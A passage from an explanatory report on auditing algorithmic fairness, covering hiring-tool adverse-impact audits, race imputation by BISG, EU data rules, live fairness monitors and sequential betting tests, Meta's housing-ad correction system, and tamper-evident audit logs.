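Individual models can fall well below 0.8 even when the average is 0.93. The standard deviation, a measure of how much the models' ratios varied, was 0.10. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about one model in ten would have fallen below 0.8. This is a rough estimate, and the analysis compared Black candidates with white ones even where another group did better, but it is close to what the later study found position by position.

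*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes an outside audit from the summer of 2020. Pymetrics funded it through a grant to the auditors' university, paid in full before the auditors delivered their findings. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though the paper says they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

The auditors checked whether pymetrics tested its models for adverse impact before releasing them. They examined the company's code and the working files for seven completed models, with full data for one of them. For these tests, the company used a "bias group", usually more than 10,000 past players with equal proportions from each race and sex category. The auditors found that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly. They also fed it manipulated training data, but could not produce a biased model without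 the code flagging it.

The people who later apply for a job may differ from the bias group. A model that recommends 50 percent of the white players and 45 percent of the Black players in the bias group has a ratio of 0.9 there, but its ratio could be 0.7 among the people who apply for one job in one city. Wilson and colleagues recognised this risk and considered the company's yearly checks on models in use a reasonable safeguard, but those checks were outside the audit's agreed scope.

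The three results are therefore compatible. The outside audit tested how pymetrics built its models, the company's own analysis averaged results across models, and Bommasani and colleagues looked at real applicants one position at a time. Seven models would also have been a small sample for finding adverse impact. If a tenth of all models had it, seven picked at random would all be free of it almost half the time.

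The outside auditors had also agreed not to test combinations of race and sex, because the EEOC did not treat these as protected groups. The later study tested them and found that about 44 percent of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, compared with 26 percent for Black applicants as a whole. Some of that difference may come from the method, which compares each group with the one selected at the highest rate. That highest rate tends to rise when applicants are split into more groups.

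### People whom every employer rejects

Even a separate audit of every position would not show whether different employers are rejecting the same people. Suppose two employers each reject 50 of the same 100 applicants. About 25 people will be rejected by both if the employers' decisions are unrelated, but 50 will be if both use the same model and cut-off. Each employer's selection rate is 50 percent either way, and neither employer's records include the other's rejections.

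Because pymetrics gave every applicant a unique number, Bommasani and colleagues could follow people from one employer to another. Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent were recommended for none, as were 4 percent of those who applied to ten. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8 percent, those figures would be about 3 percent (0.418⁴) and 0.02 percent (0.418¹⁰). For a more careful comparison, the researchers used the actual rejection rates of the positions each person applied to. They found that, for every number of applications, more people were rejected from all their positions than chance would produce. But only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4 percent represents about 21 people.

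One likely reason is that pymetrics stored applicants' game results and reused them for any application within 330 days, so one poor result could affect many applications. It also used 42 models for positions at more than one employer.

Some applicants may also have been weaker candidates for most of the jobs. The comparison with chance assumes that everyone who applies to a position is equally likely to be recommended, so real differences in ability would also produce extra total rejections. To support their explanation, the researchers cited an experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies and total rejections were about as common as chance would predict. But the economists had designed the applications to be equally appealing apart from traits such as race and sex, so differences in ability could hardly have produced extra total rejections.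 The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of sharing a vendor from the effect of real differences between applicants.

The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them, but most people apply to only a few positions. In a simulation where applicants tried positions related to those they had actually chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

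### Guessing race from names and addresses

Nearly 60 percent of the applicants in the pymetrics data had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues left these applicants out instead of guessing their race, and had no names to guess from. They expect that this made them undercount adverse impact, because some affected applicants were excluded and some positions had too few labelled applicants to test. They are probably right about the number of affected people, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who state their race fare differently from those who do not.

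Other auditors guess people's group labels. US lenders are generally barred from asking about race when someone applies for credit other than a mortgage, so regulators have estimated it, starting with a 2013 case about car loans from Ally Bank. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) report in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that insurance regulators in Colorado and New York are considering or allowing similar methods.

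The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with where they live:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) ÷ *T*

P(race | surname) comes from census tables of surnames. P(area | race) is the share of all people of that race who live in the area. *T* is the sum of the same product over all races, so that the probabilities add up to 1. A newer version also uses first names.

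Suppose, with only two races for simplicity, that 40 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 percent are white. One neighbourhood is home to 3 of every 10,000 Black people in the country and 1 of every 10,000 white people. The probability that a resident with this surname is Black is 0.4 × 3 ÷ (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or 67 percent. In a richer neighbourhood, home to 0.5 of every 10,000 Black people and 2 of every 10,000 white people, the probability is 14 percent. An auditor who assigns everyone to the likelier race would label all residents with this surname as Black in the first neighbourhood and as white in the richer one, mislabelling every Black person with the surname in the richer neighbourhood.

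The formula also assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated. This assumption often fails because relatives live near one another. *STRATA* (2025), which presents an alternative method, cites an error rate of 15.1 percent for BISG among Florida voters. It adds that BISG often misclassifies members of racial minorities in affluent areas as white.

An accuracy of 85 percent may sound good enough for an audit, but the errors mix the groups. Xin and colleagues show that, in the simplest case, the result for each labelled group is a weighted average of the results for the true groups:

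measured rate = sum of (share of the labelled group from each true group × that group's true rate)

Suppose 1,540 white and 460 Black people apply for a job. The tool advances 60 percent of the white applicants and 45 percent of the Black applicants, so the true impact ratio is 0.75. The auditor's method labels 400 people as Black, of whom 300 are, and 1,600 as white, of whom 1,440 are, so 87 percent of the labels are correct. The measured rate is 0.75 × 45 + 0.25 × 60 = 48.75 percent for the group labelled Black and 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 45 = 58.5 percent for the group labelled white. The measured ratio is therefore 0.83, and the tool appears to pass the four-fifths rule when it actually fails.

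This calculation assumes that mislabelled people fare the same as others of their race. That may not be true with BISG, because its errors depend on where people live. For example, Black applicants in rich areas may have gone to better schools, and a hiring tool may favour them for it. The next table keeps the same labels and true rates and changes only who advances within each race.

| | Mislabelled people fare like others of their race | Mislabelled people fare differently |
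|---|---|---|
| Black applicants labelled Black | 135 of 300 advance | 111 of 300 advance |
| White applicants labelled Black | 60 of 100 advance | 45 of 100 advance |
| Black applicants labelled white | 72 of 160 advance | 96 of 160 advance |
| White applicants labelled white | 864 of 1,440 advance | 879 of 1,440 advance |
| True impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Measured impact ratio | 0.83 | 0.64 |

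The same labelling errors can therefore shrink or exaggerate the gap. Xin and colleagues found both effects when they linked North Carolina voters, who had stated their own race, to car insurance premiums by zip code. The errors varied with an area's racial mix and prosperity, and still correlated with premiums after the researchers controlled for other factors. Among earlier studies, two analyses of mortgage data found that BISG overstated racial gaps, while a study of loan approvals found that it understated them. *STRATA* reports that the errors distorted gaps in small-business loan approval rates by up to 43 percent.

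Statistical corrections for guessed labels need assumptions of their own. Xin and colleagues describe one that works only if surnames are unrelated to the outcome once race, location and other recorded factors are accounted for. That would be a risky assumption for a hiring tool that reads applicants' names. Without such assumptions, guessed labels can establish only a range for the true gap, as with applicants whose group is unknown.

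### Article 4a in Europe

Asking people for their race or ethnicity avoids these errors, at least for those who answer. But European Union data protection law allows organisations to process "special categories" of personal data only on specific grounds. These categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age.

The AI Act gave providers of high-risk systems one such ground, for finding and correcting bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, extended this ground in Article 4a to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Its preamble notes that deployers can also cause bias. In the warehouse example, the employer chose the cut-off of 0.65, so it may need to check the cut-off's effect on different ethnic groups itself.

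Strict necessity remains the test, and for the newly included organisations the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Everyone who relies on the article must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
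- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

Some of these safeguards make auditing harder. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would prevent an employer from giving applicants' ethnicity to the tool's provider or to an independent auditor, who might then see only the finished calculations. Deleting the data protects applicants, but a later auditor may then be unable to recalculate the results.

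The extended permission also creates no duty to test for bias. An employer that does not want to know its impact ratios by ethnicity can choose not to collect the data. If an employer does ask applicants for their ethnicity, Article 4a does not require them to answer.

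## Monitoring decisions as they are made

Suppose the employer in the warehouse example raises its cut-off in February and rejects more women as a result. A yearly audit in December would find the gap ten months later. A live monitor recalculates the gap after each decision and raises an alarm when the gap passes a limit.

### From one decision to an alarm

Baumeister and colleagues built their streaming monitor, FairMon, on RTLola, a language for specifying what a monitor should calculate. Input streams carry the facts of each decision, such as the applicant's sex and whether the tool advanced the application. Output streams hold the figures the monitor calculates from those facts. A trigger raises an alarm whenever its condition is true.

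One of FairMon's rules checks demographic parity, with some tolerance:

−ε ≤ P(A = 1 | G = 1) − P(A = 1 | G = 0) ≤ ε

In the hiring example, A is 1 if the application advances, G is 1 for women and 0 for men, and ε is the largest gap the employer will tolerate. The trigger is the opposite of the rule:

`trigger abs(a.prob(given: g) - a.prob(given: ¬g)) > ε`

FairMon raises an alarm if the share of women who advance differs from the share of men who advance by more than ε.

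Suppose the employer sets ε at 0.1 and uses the last 30 days of decisions. In that time 100 of 200 men and 60 of 150 women have advanced, so the gap is exactly 10 points. Then the tool rejects the woman who applied to be a warehouse manager:

1. The hiring software sends the monitor a new record: woman, rejected.
2. The monitor raises the count of women from 150 to 151 and leaves the count of women who advanced at 60.
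3. The women's rate falls from 40 to 39.7 percent.
4. The gap is now 10.3 points, and the monitor raises an alarm.

If the tool then rejects two men in a row, the men's rate falls to 49.5 percent, the gap shrinks to 9.8 points and the alarm stops. An alarm can also start without a new decision, when the decision to advance a woman 30 days ago drops out of the window.

FairMon can also calculate rates over the whole history, which makes them steadier but slower to react. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) show in *Algorithmic Fairness* that after *n* decisions, the latest one can move such an average by at most 1/*n*. Suppose 45 percent of the first 5,000 women advance, then 30 percent of the next 500. The rate over the whole history is still 43.6 percent, while a window covering the last 500 women gives 30 percent.

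Small counts cause trouble at the start. If the first woman to apply is rejected, the women's rate is zero. FairMon can smooth the rate by adding *k* imaginary people, of whom a share *p* received the favourable decision:

smoothed rate = (favourable decisions + *k* × *p*) ÷ (all decisions + *k*)

With *k* = 20 and *p* = 0.45, the rate after that first rejection is 9 ÷ 21, or 43 percent. An older version of the researchers' rule for COMPAS, the reoffending tool, started each group with 100 imaginary reoffenders, 50 of them rated high risk. Smoothing prevents some early false alarms, but it pulls every group towards the same rate, so it can hide a real gap in a small group for a long time.

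### Google Play in December 2025

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give reasons for every moderation decision, and a public database collects these reasons. Baumeister and colleagues connected FairMon to the database and ran it on the decisions the Google Play Store reported for December 2025. For each language, the monitor calculated the daily share of decisions made automatically.

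For Italian and English content, the share stayed above 90 percent all month. For German, it varied widely and often fell below 80 percent, but came close to 100 percent on weekends, including 7 and 14 December. The researchers suggest that Google may have too few moderators fluent in some languages and may rely too much on automation.

Moderators who take weekends off would produce the same pattern. If software makes 800 decisions about German content every day and people make another 200 on weekdays, the automated share rises from 80 percent on weekdays to 100 percent on Sundays without any change in the software's workload. The test also did not measure whether the decisions were right, so it cannot show whether German speakers were better or worse off. Readers cannot check the exact rule from the paper, because its appendix prints a version of the COMPAS rule under the heading for the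 language test.

At this scale, loading the records takes far longer than doing the arithmetic. The researchers needed almost two hours to load one day of Instagram's reports, about 5.5 million records. One of their rules used only about 380,000 of these, and querying the database for only those records cut the loading time to eight minutes. By comparison, the monitors in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* updated their results in less than a millisecond per decision.

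### Why frequent checks raise false alarms

FairMon's trigger compares the gap between two groups' rates with a limit, without allowing for chance. Even if the tool advances men and women at the same underlying rate of 45 percent, a window with 200 men and 150 women will have a gap of more than 10 points about 6 percent of the time.

The employer could instead run a significance test every week. At the 5 percent level, a fair tool has a 95 percent chance of passing each test. If the applicants are different each week, so that the tests are independent, the chance of passing all 52 in a year is 0.95⁵², or about 7 percent. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore about 93 percent.

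Each week, an auditor might instead retest all the data collected since January. Because successive tests then share most of their data, the chance of a false alarm during the year is lower, roughly one in three. But this chance rises with every further test, and an auditor who never stops testing will eventually get a false alarm.

In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) tried two simple ways to test repeatedly, using data on credit defaults, the US census and health insurance. One was to collect a batch of decisions, test it at the usual significance level, and repeat both steps until a test came out significant. This produced far too many false alarms. In the few cases where it detected a real gap faster than the researchers' own method, it also raised false alarms on fair models more than half the time.

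The second method halved the significance level with each batch. An auditor who starts with 5 percent tests the first batch at 2.5 percent, the second at 1.25 percent and the tenth at about 0.005 percent. These levels never add up to more than 5 percent. The method is valid when conditions stay the same, but it soon requires very strong evidence and was slower to detect real gaps.

### Betting against the tool

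The method that Chugg and colleagues propose lets an auditor look after every decision. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets repeatedly that the tool treats two groups differently. If the stake grows large enough, the auditor raises an alarm. After *t* pairs of applicants, one from each group, the stake is

*K*ₜ = the product of 1 + *λ*ₛ(*a*ₛ − *b*ₛ) over all pairs *s* = 1, 2, …, *t*

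- *a*ₛ is the tool's decision about the man in pair *s*: 1 if he advances and 0 if not.
- *b*ₛ is the same for the woman.
- *λ*ₛ is the bet, a number between −1 and 1 that the auditor must choose before seeing the pair. A positive bet pays off when the man advances and the woman does not. A negative bet pays off in the opposite case.
- α is the chance of a false alarm that the auditor will accept. The alarm goes off when *K*ₜ reaches 1/α, which is 20 if α is 0.05.

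With a constant bet of 0.2, the first five pairs might go like this:

| Pair | Man | Woman | *a* − *b* | Stake multiplied by | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | advances | rejected | 1 | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | advances | advances | 0 | 1 | 1.20 |
| 3 | rejected | advances | −1 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 4 | advances | rejected | 1 | 1.2 | 1.15 |
| 5 | advances | rejected | 1 | 1.2 | 1.38 |

If the tool is fair, *a* − *b* averages zero, so the expected stake stays at 1 however the auditor bets. The auditor stops if the stake reaches 20, and *q* is the chance that this ever happens. Because the stake can never be negative, its expected value is at least 20 × *q*. That value cannot exceed 1, so *q* is at most 1/20. This bound holds however many times the auditor looks at the results. The general result, Ville's inequality, dates from the 1930s.

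The bets affect how fast the auditor detects a real gap. If 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women advance, the man alone advances in 30 percent of pairs and the woman alone in 20 percent. The best constant bet is then 0.2. With that bet, the stake tends to grow by about 1 percent per pair and reaches 20 after roughly 300 pairs. With a bet of 0.5, the stake tends to shrink because each loss halves it, even though the auditor is right about the direction of the gap.

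An auditor does not know the best bet in advance, so Chugg and colleagues set it with a rule called Online Newton Step. The bet starts at zero, and the rule adjusts it after each pair according to what would have paid off so far, keeping it between -0.5 and 0.5. In their experiments, the betting test kept false alarms below the chosen level and was almost always the fastest method for a given false-alarm rate.

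Being able to check the results at any time requires more data. A single significance test would need only about 190 men and 190 women to detect a difference at the same observed rates. Halving the gap between the rates makes the expected wait a little more than four times as long.

Few employers would want an alarm for a gap of half a point. To tolerate gaps up to ε, the auditor plays two games, one betting that men lead by more than ε and the other that women do. The stakes are multiplied by 1 + *λ*(*a* − *b* − ε) in the first game and 1 + *λ*(*b* − *a* − ε) in the second. With two games, the auditor raises an alarm only when one of the stakes reaches 2/α, or 40. Comparing many groups requires a similar adjustment. With ten comparisons, the auditor could allow each a false-alarm chance of 0.5 percent and wait for a stake of 200.

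If the data run out before the stake reaches 20, the auditor may draw a random number between 0 and 1 and raise the alarm if the stake is at least 20 times that number. This optional step detects more real gaps and keeps the overall false-alarm rate below 5 percent, but it would be awkward in a public audit. An auditor whose final stake is 8 would have a 40 percent chance of declaring the tool unfair, and two auditors with identical data could reach opposite conclusions.

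### Intervals around each rate

A bet can show that a gap exists without measuring its size. *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, by Thomas Henzinger and colleagues, describes monitors that instead calculate a range for the fairness measure after every decision. If a monitor is "pointwise sound", its range has, say, a 95 percent chance of containing the true value at any one moment. A "uniformly sound" monitor meets a stricter standard, with a 95 percent chance that all its ranges are right, including future ones.

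Cano and colleagues give formulas for the simplest case, in which a group's true rate stays constant. The interval is the observed rate plus or minus *w*, where *n* is the number of decisions, δ is the accepted chance of error and ln is the natural logarithm:

right at one look: *w* = √[ln(2/δ) ÷ 2*n*]

right at every look: *w* = √[1.1 × (2 ln(π ln *n* ÷ √6) + ln(2/δ)) ÷ *n*]

| Decisions in the group | *w* for one look, δ = 0.05 | *w* for every look, δ = 0.05 |
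|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | 28.2 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 9.4 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |

An employer that checks a dashboard every morning needs the figures in the last column. With observed rates of 50 and 40 percent and a combined error chance of 5 percent, the two groups' intervals would stop overlapping only after about 4,000 people in each group, compared with roughly 300 pairs for the best bet. Much of that difference arises because these formulas are loose, and statisticians have tighter ones. But the intervals give a range for the gap, which an employer needs to decide whether to withdraw the tool or only investigate.

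### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A monitor can calculate selection rates immediately, but error rates such as those in equalized odds also require the eventual outcome. FairMon's rule for COMPAS stores each defendant's score and group for two years to match them with any later offence. It raises an alarm if the share of reoffenders scored above 6 differs between groups by more than 10 percentage points. If a provider updates such a tool every three months, it will have released eight newer versions by the time a version's first two-year outcomes are complete.

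Other outcomes never arrive. Cano and colleagues note that research on lending usually assumes that the bank learns whether each applicant would have repaid, whatever it decided. In practice a bank learns this only about people who received a loan. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply:

| | Approved | Approved and repaid | Rejected | Possible true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
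| Group X | 60 | 54 | 40 | 57% to 100% |
| Group Y | 40 | 36 | 60 | 38% to 100% |

The lower limit on each group's true positive rate assumes that everyone the bank rejected would have repaid, and the upper limit assumes that nobody would have. The ranges overlap, so the bank cannot tell which group's good borrowers it rejects more often, and more months of the same data would not narrow the ranges. The bank does know that 90 percent of approved borrowers in each group repaid, but this is the positive predictive value, which can be equal even when the true positive rates are far apart.

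The bank could narrow them by approving a few rejected applicants at random. If it rejects 1,000 people, lends to 50 of them anyway and 30 repay, it can estimate that about 600 of the 1,000 would have repaid, give or take about 140. Each of the 50 has a weight of 20 because they represent 20 people. Chugg and colleagues' test accepts such weights, though large ones make it slower. The test cannot correct for people who have no chance of appearing in the data, such as applicants whom a bank always turns down.

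### When the applicants change

A monitor can raise an alarm because the tool changed or because the applicants did, and sometimes the tool's own decisions change who applies. Suppose 100 women apply in January and the tool advances 40 of them, compared with half of the men. Women hear about this, and by June, 40 of those the tool would have rejected no longer apply. The tool now advances 40 of 60 women, or 67 percent. The monitor would show women advancing at a higher rate than men, although the tool is the same and no more women advance than before.

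To separate the two causes, the employer can run the tool on the same old applications every week. If those applications' scores stay the same, the applicants have changed. This check works for a tool that scores each application on its own, but it would not explain why fewer women apply.

Changing conditions also weaken the statistical guarantees. Cano and colleagues describe a process that alternates between long stretches in which 90 percent of results are favourable and equally long ones in which 10 percent are. The long-run rate is 50 percent, but a monitor that assumes a constant rate would report a bias with high confidence during the first stretch. Better methods require some assumption about the pattern, such as how quickly the process settles into its long-run average or how much each decision changes the next person's chances. Without any such assumption, no monitor can estimate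 the long-run rate, because the system might change the day after the last observation.

Chugg and colleagues' betting test needs weaker assumptions because it checks only whether a gap has appeared. In one experiment, they switched from a fair model to an unfair one after 400 rounds. The betting test detected the switch and stayed within its false-alarm limit, while the method that halves the significance level sometimes exceeded its limit. But the betting test guarantees an eventual alarm only if the gap persists, so it might never flag a tool that treats women unfairly for three weeks and then treats them fairly again.

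Selection rates can also stay level while people pay more to meet the standard. In an example from *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, a college announces the exam grade it requires, and students can then pay for private lessons to reach it. The monitor tracks "social burden", the average amount that truly qualified students spend to reach that grade. To calculate it, the college would need to know what students spent and which of them were truly qualified, and an ordinary admissions log contains neither.

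### Systems that produce text

A monitor can count a hiring tool's scores or decisions directly, but someone has to judge whether a chatbot's answer is, for example, demeaning. People cannot read millions of answers a day, so a second model usually scores them, and the monitor counts those scores.

Suppose 1 percent of a chatbot's answers are demeaning, both to people who write standard English and to people who write in a dialect. The scoring model catches 80 percent of the demeaning answers, but it also wrongly flags 2 percent of the acceptable answers in standard English and 5 percent of those that echo the dialect. The monitor will show rates of 2.8 and 5.8 percent, and the whole gap comes from the scoring model, since the chatbot demeans both groups equally often. More data would only make the false alarm more certain, because a test that stays valid however often the results are checked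 is valid only for the scoring model's labels, whether or not those labels are correct.

To correct for this, people need to check a random sample of answers from each group, including answers that the scoring model did not flag. They have to repeat the check whenever either model changes, because an update to the scoring model alone could double the reported rate.

### Meta's correction of housing ads

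Cano and colleagues use the term "enforcer" for software that acts on an alarm automatically. One of their designs leaves decisions alone if the final rate is likely to fall within a target range and reverses them otherwise. In hiring, this would mean reversing decisions about individuals because of their sex or race, and Title VII bars employers from altering employment test results on that basis. Meta has used a gentler correction for housing ads.

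According to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of *United States v. Meta Platforms*, the government alleged in June 2022 that Meta's housing ad system discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. Meta's software predicts who will find an ad relevant, and those predictions can favour one group even when the advertiser targets everyone in a city. Under a settlement the court approved the same month, Meta paid a $115,054 penalty, the legal maximum at the time, and agreed to build a "Variance Reduction System".

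The system compares two sets of shares. The eligible shares describe the people the advertiser wanted to reach, with each person weighted by how many ads of any kind Meta showed them in the past 30 days. The delivery shares describe who was shown the housing ad. Variance is half the sum of the differences, the same distance that dataset auditors use to compare a dataset with a population:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible share − delivery share|

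An impression is one showing of an ad to one person. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50 percent, but women receive 60 percent of an ad's impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10 percent.

When the variance is too high, the system changes the ad's bids. Ads compete in an auction for each space on a user's screen, and the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user acts on the ad + quality score

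Suppose a housing ad with a bid of 10, an estimated chance of 0.05 and a quality score of 0.1 competes to be shown to a man. Its total value is 10 × 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.6, so it loses to an ad worth 0.7. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.3, the total value rises to 0.75 and the man sees the housing ad. The component that chooses the adjustment does not receive the individual user's race or sex. It uses the latest measured variance and a numerical summary of the user, and has learned from past data which adjustments tend to reduce the variance.

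In January 2023 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* announced targets for "coverage", the share of housing ads whose variance must stay below a limit. Meta proposed and pays the reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, and the department consented to the choice. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the fifth of its reports, covers May to August 2024:

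| | Target, ads with 300 or more impressions | Achieved | Target, ads with more than 1,000 | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, as it had in Guidehouse's reports on early 2023, mid-2023 and early 2024. The targets still allow almost a fifth of housing ads to have a variance by race above 10 percent.

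Guidehouse's coverage figures matched Meta's exactly. Guidehouse calculated them from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, so the match confirms the arithmetic but not the underlying counts. Because Guidehouse had no data on individual users, it tested Meta's method on artificial data. The results of this test depended on the minimum probability the software required before assigning someone a race from their surname and address. Guidehouse accepted Meta's threshold of 50 percent as standard practice. In the real data, it found that some samples of users were smaller than planned and that the calculation omitted some impressions, such as those where the user's location was unknown. It estimated that these problems together could not have changed the verdict.

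Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system without Meta's help. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for things such as golf, hair products and university courses, and labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad to switch the correction on. They targeted the ads at North Carolina voters, whose race and sex appear in public records. In all 18 pairs used to measure variance by race, the variance was above 10 percent without the correction and below 10 percent with it.

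The researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the delivery shares of the corrected ads. This almost guarantees that the corrected ads look close to the target. The change in delivery between the uncorrected and corrected ads does not depend on that estimate. Black users received 60 to 65 percent of impressions for the uncorrected hair-product ad, and 43 to 44 percent when it carried the housing label.

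With the correction, ads reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average for the same budget, and reaching each person cost 12 percent more. In four of six comparisons for the hair-product ad, both groups saw the ad less often than before. The settlement permits this because it measures shares, not totals. Imana and colleagues tried an alternative that splits the advertiser's budget, and it reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did.

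The researchers also criticise the targets. Variance is calculated from impressions, so an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would look perfectly balanced if the eligible audience were half men and half women. Coverage is calculated from the number of ads, so a small ad counts as much as a large one. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19 percent received 79 percent of the impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could have met the target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers have no evidence that it did so, and recommend that the reviewer check.

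Meta said in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend the system to job and credit ads, for which the settlement set no targets. When Imana and colleagues labeled the hair-product ad as an employment or credit ad, 55 to 60 percent of impressions went to Black users, much closer to the uncorrected result. The test covered one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that the voluntary version was weaker than the one with court-backed targets.

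The settlement's term ended on 27 June 2026, as did the court's oversight and the required reviews. It is unclear whether Meta still corrects housing ads. An outsider could find out by repeating the paired-ad experiment, which needs only an ordinary advertiser's account. The original 36 pairs had a budget of $20 per ad, or $1,440 in total.

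## What an audit log records and how tampering is detected

Suppose a live monitor shows that the hiring tool began rejecting more women in March. To find out what changed, someone has to go back to individual decisions. The log entry for the warehouse applicant would show that the tool rejected her and which model version it used, but not what text the tool read or who approved the model.

### What a useful entry holds

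Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a fuller record. Their "audit trail" is a time-ordered, tamper-evident log that links technical events, such as a training run, with decisions by people, such as an approval. They designed it for large language models, but most of it suits any system that makes decisions about people. Applied to the hiring tool, it would cover the following:

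| What to record | In the hiring example | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 14:02:11 | Find the version and settings in use at that moment |
| Input, or a reference to it | Pointer to the stored application | Run the same application again |
| Output | Score 0.61, rejected | Compare it with the email the applicant received |
| Model and prompt version | Model 3.2, prompt 14 | Check whether an update changed the result |
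| Settings | Cut-off 0.65 | Separate the employer's choices from the provider's |
| Tools called | Search of the job requirements | See what other information affected the score |
| Reviewer | None | Establish whether a person checked or overrode the decision |
| Approver of this version | Head of recruitment, 12 January | Ask why the employer put it into use |

The prompt is the fixed set of instructions that a tool built on a language model receives with every application. Changing its wording can alter the scores even if the model stays the same.

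Events in this framework carry shared identifiers for the model, the dataset and the deployment (one installation of the model in use). An investigator can use these to go from a rejection to the separate entry that records the approval, so the approval doesn't have to appear in every decision's entry. People write three kinds of entry themselves: approvals, waivers that allow a departure from a normal control, and attestations, such as a statement that a licence permits the use of some data. Each of these includes a name, a reason and a scope. Ojewale and colleagues note that the software that engineers use to track training runs often omits who approved a change and why.

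They also recommend keeping personal data out of the log where possible by storing a reference to the application and a "hash" of it instead. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a piece of data. Beshane (2026) points out in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that a hash gives little privacy to a field with few possible values. If an entry contained the hash of a two-decimal score between 0 and 1 and nothing else, anyone could hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matched.

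Logs for software agents, which carry out tasks by calling other programs, need more fields. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) records the action a model proposed separately from the command that ran. It also records the rules used to check the action, any human approval, the effects, the documents and code involved, and any other agent that delegated the task. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, which varies between models and can be an unreliable guide to what caused an action.

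Separate fields make a log much easier to search. In one test, researchers planted a failure in a simulated log and looked for the safety check on the harmful action. A plain text search returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned just the correct one. The researchers created both the failure and the searches, so the gain could be smaller in a real investigation.

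*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs still don't record how people delegated work to a system, supervised it and corrected it. For example, a reviewer's name doesn't show whether the reviewer read the application. Logging when the reviewer opened and closed each application would at least expose someone who approved 200 rejections in ten minutes.

### From a complaint back to an approval

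Ojewale and colleagues illustrate their framework with an invented bank whose chatbot, BankGPT, answers questions about mortgages. The bank built it by training another company's language model further on its own customer service transcripts. Some months after the launch, a customer follows the chatbot's guidance, and the bank's underwriters then find the recommended mortgage unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile. A loan officer passes on the complaint. With a full audit trail, investigators could work backwards:

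1. The date and channel of the conversation lead to the deployment that served the customer. Entries about the rollout show which customers could use it at the time.
2. Configuration entries give the prompt, the settings that control how long and varied the answers are, and the product catalogues the chatbot could search.
3. The deployment entry identifies the model version. Training entries for that version give the dataset and code, and evaluation entries give its test results at sign-off.
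4. Approval entries name the person who authorised the version and the conditions attached. Waiver entries record any exceptions.

Suppose the approval covered only general explanations of mortgages, and a later prompt change allowed the chatbot to recommend a particular mortgage. Before interviewing anyone, the investigators would know from the trail that the chatbot had been operating outside its approved scope. They would still have to work out why it gave this customer that advice, because the trail shows only the order of events.

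Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source Python library that implements part of the design. They have not tested whether real investigators work faster or reach better conclusions with it, and they call for studies of how auditors and regulators use such records.

An audit log may also miss changes made by a company's suppliers. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software and compliance teams. Their paper, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describes how hard it is for firms that build hiring tools on another company's model to get the technical information they need. These firms cannot log a model update that the supplier never discloses. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that suppliers publish signed references to their own log entries, with version numbers and hashes but no confidential content. A customer could then check that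 the supplier's record exists and has not changed, but only if the supplier agrees to publish the reference.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

An employer facing a discrimination claim might be tempted to edit its log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by calculating each entry's fingerprint from both its content and the fingerprint before it:

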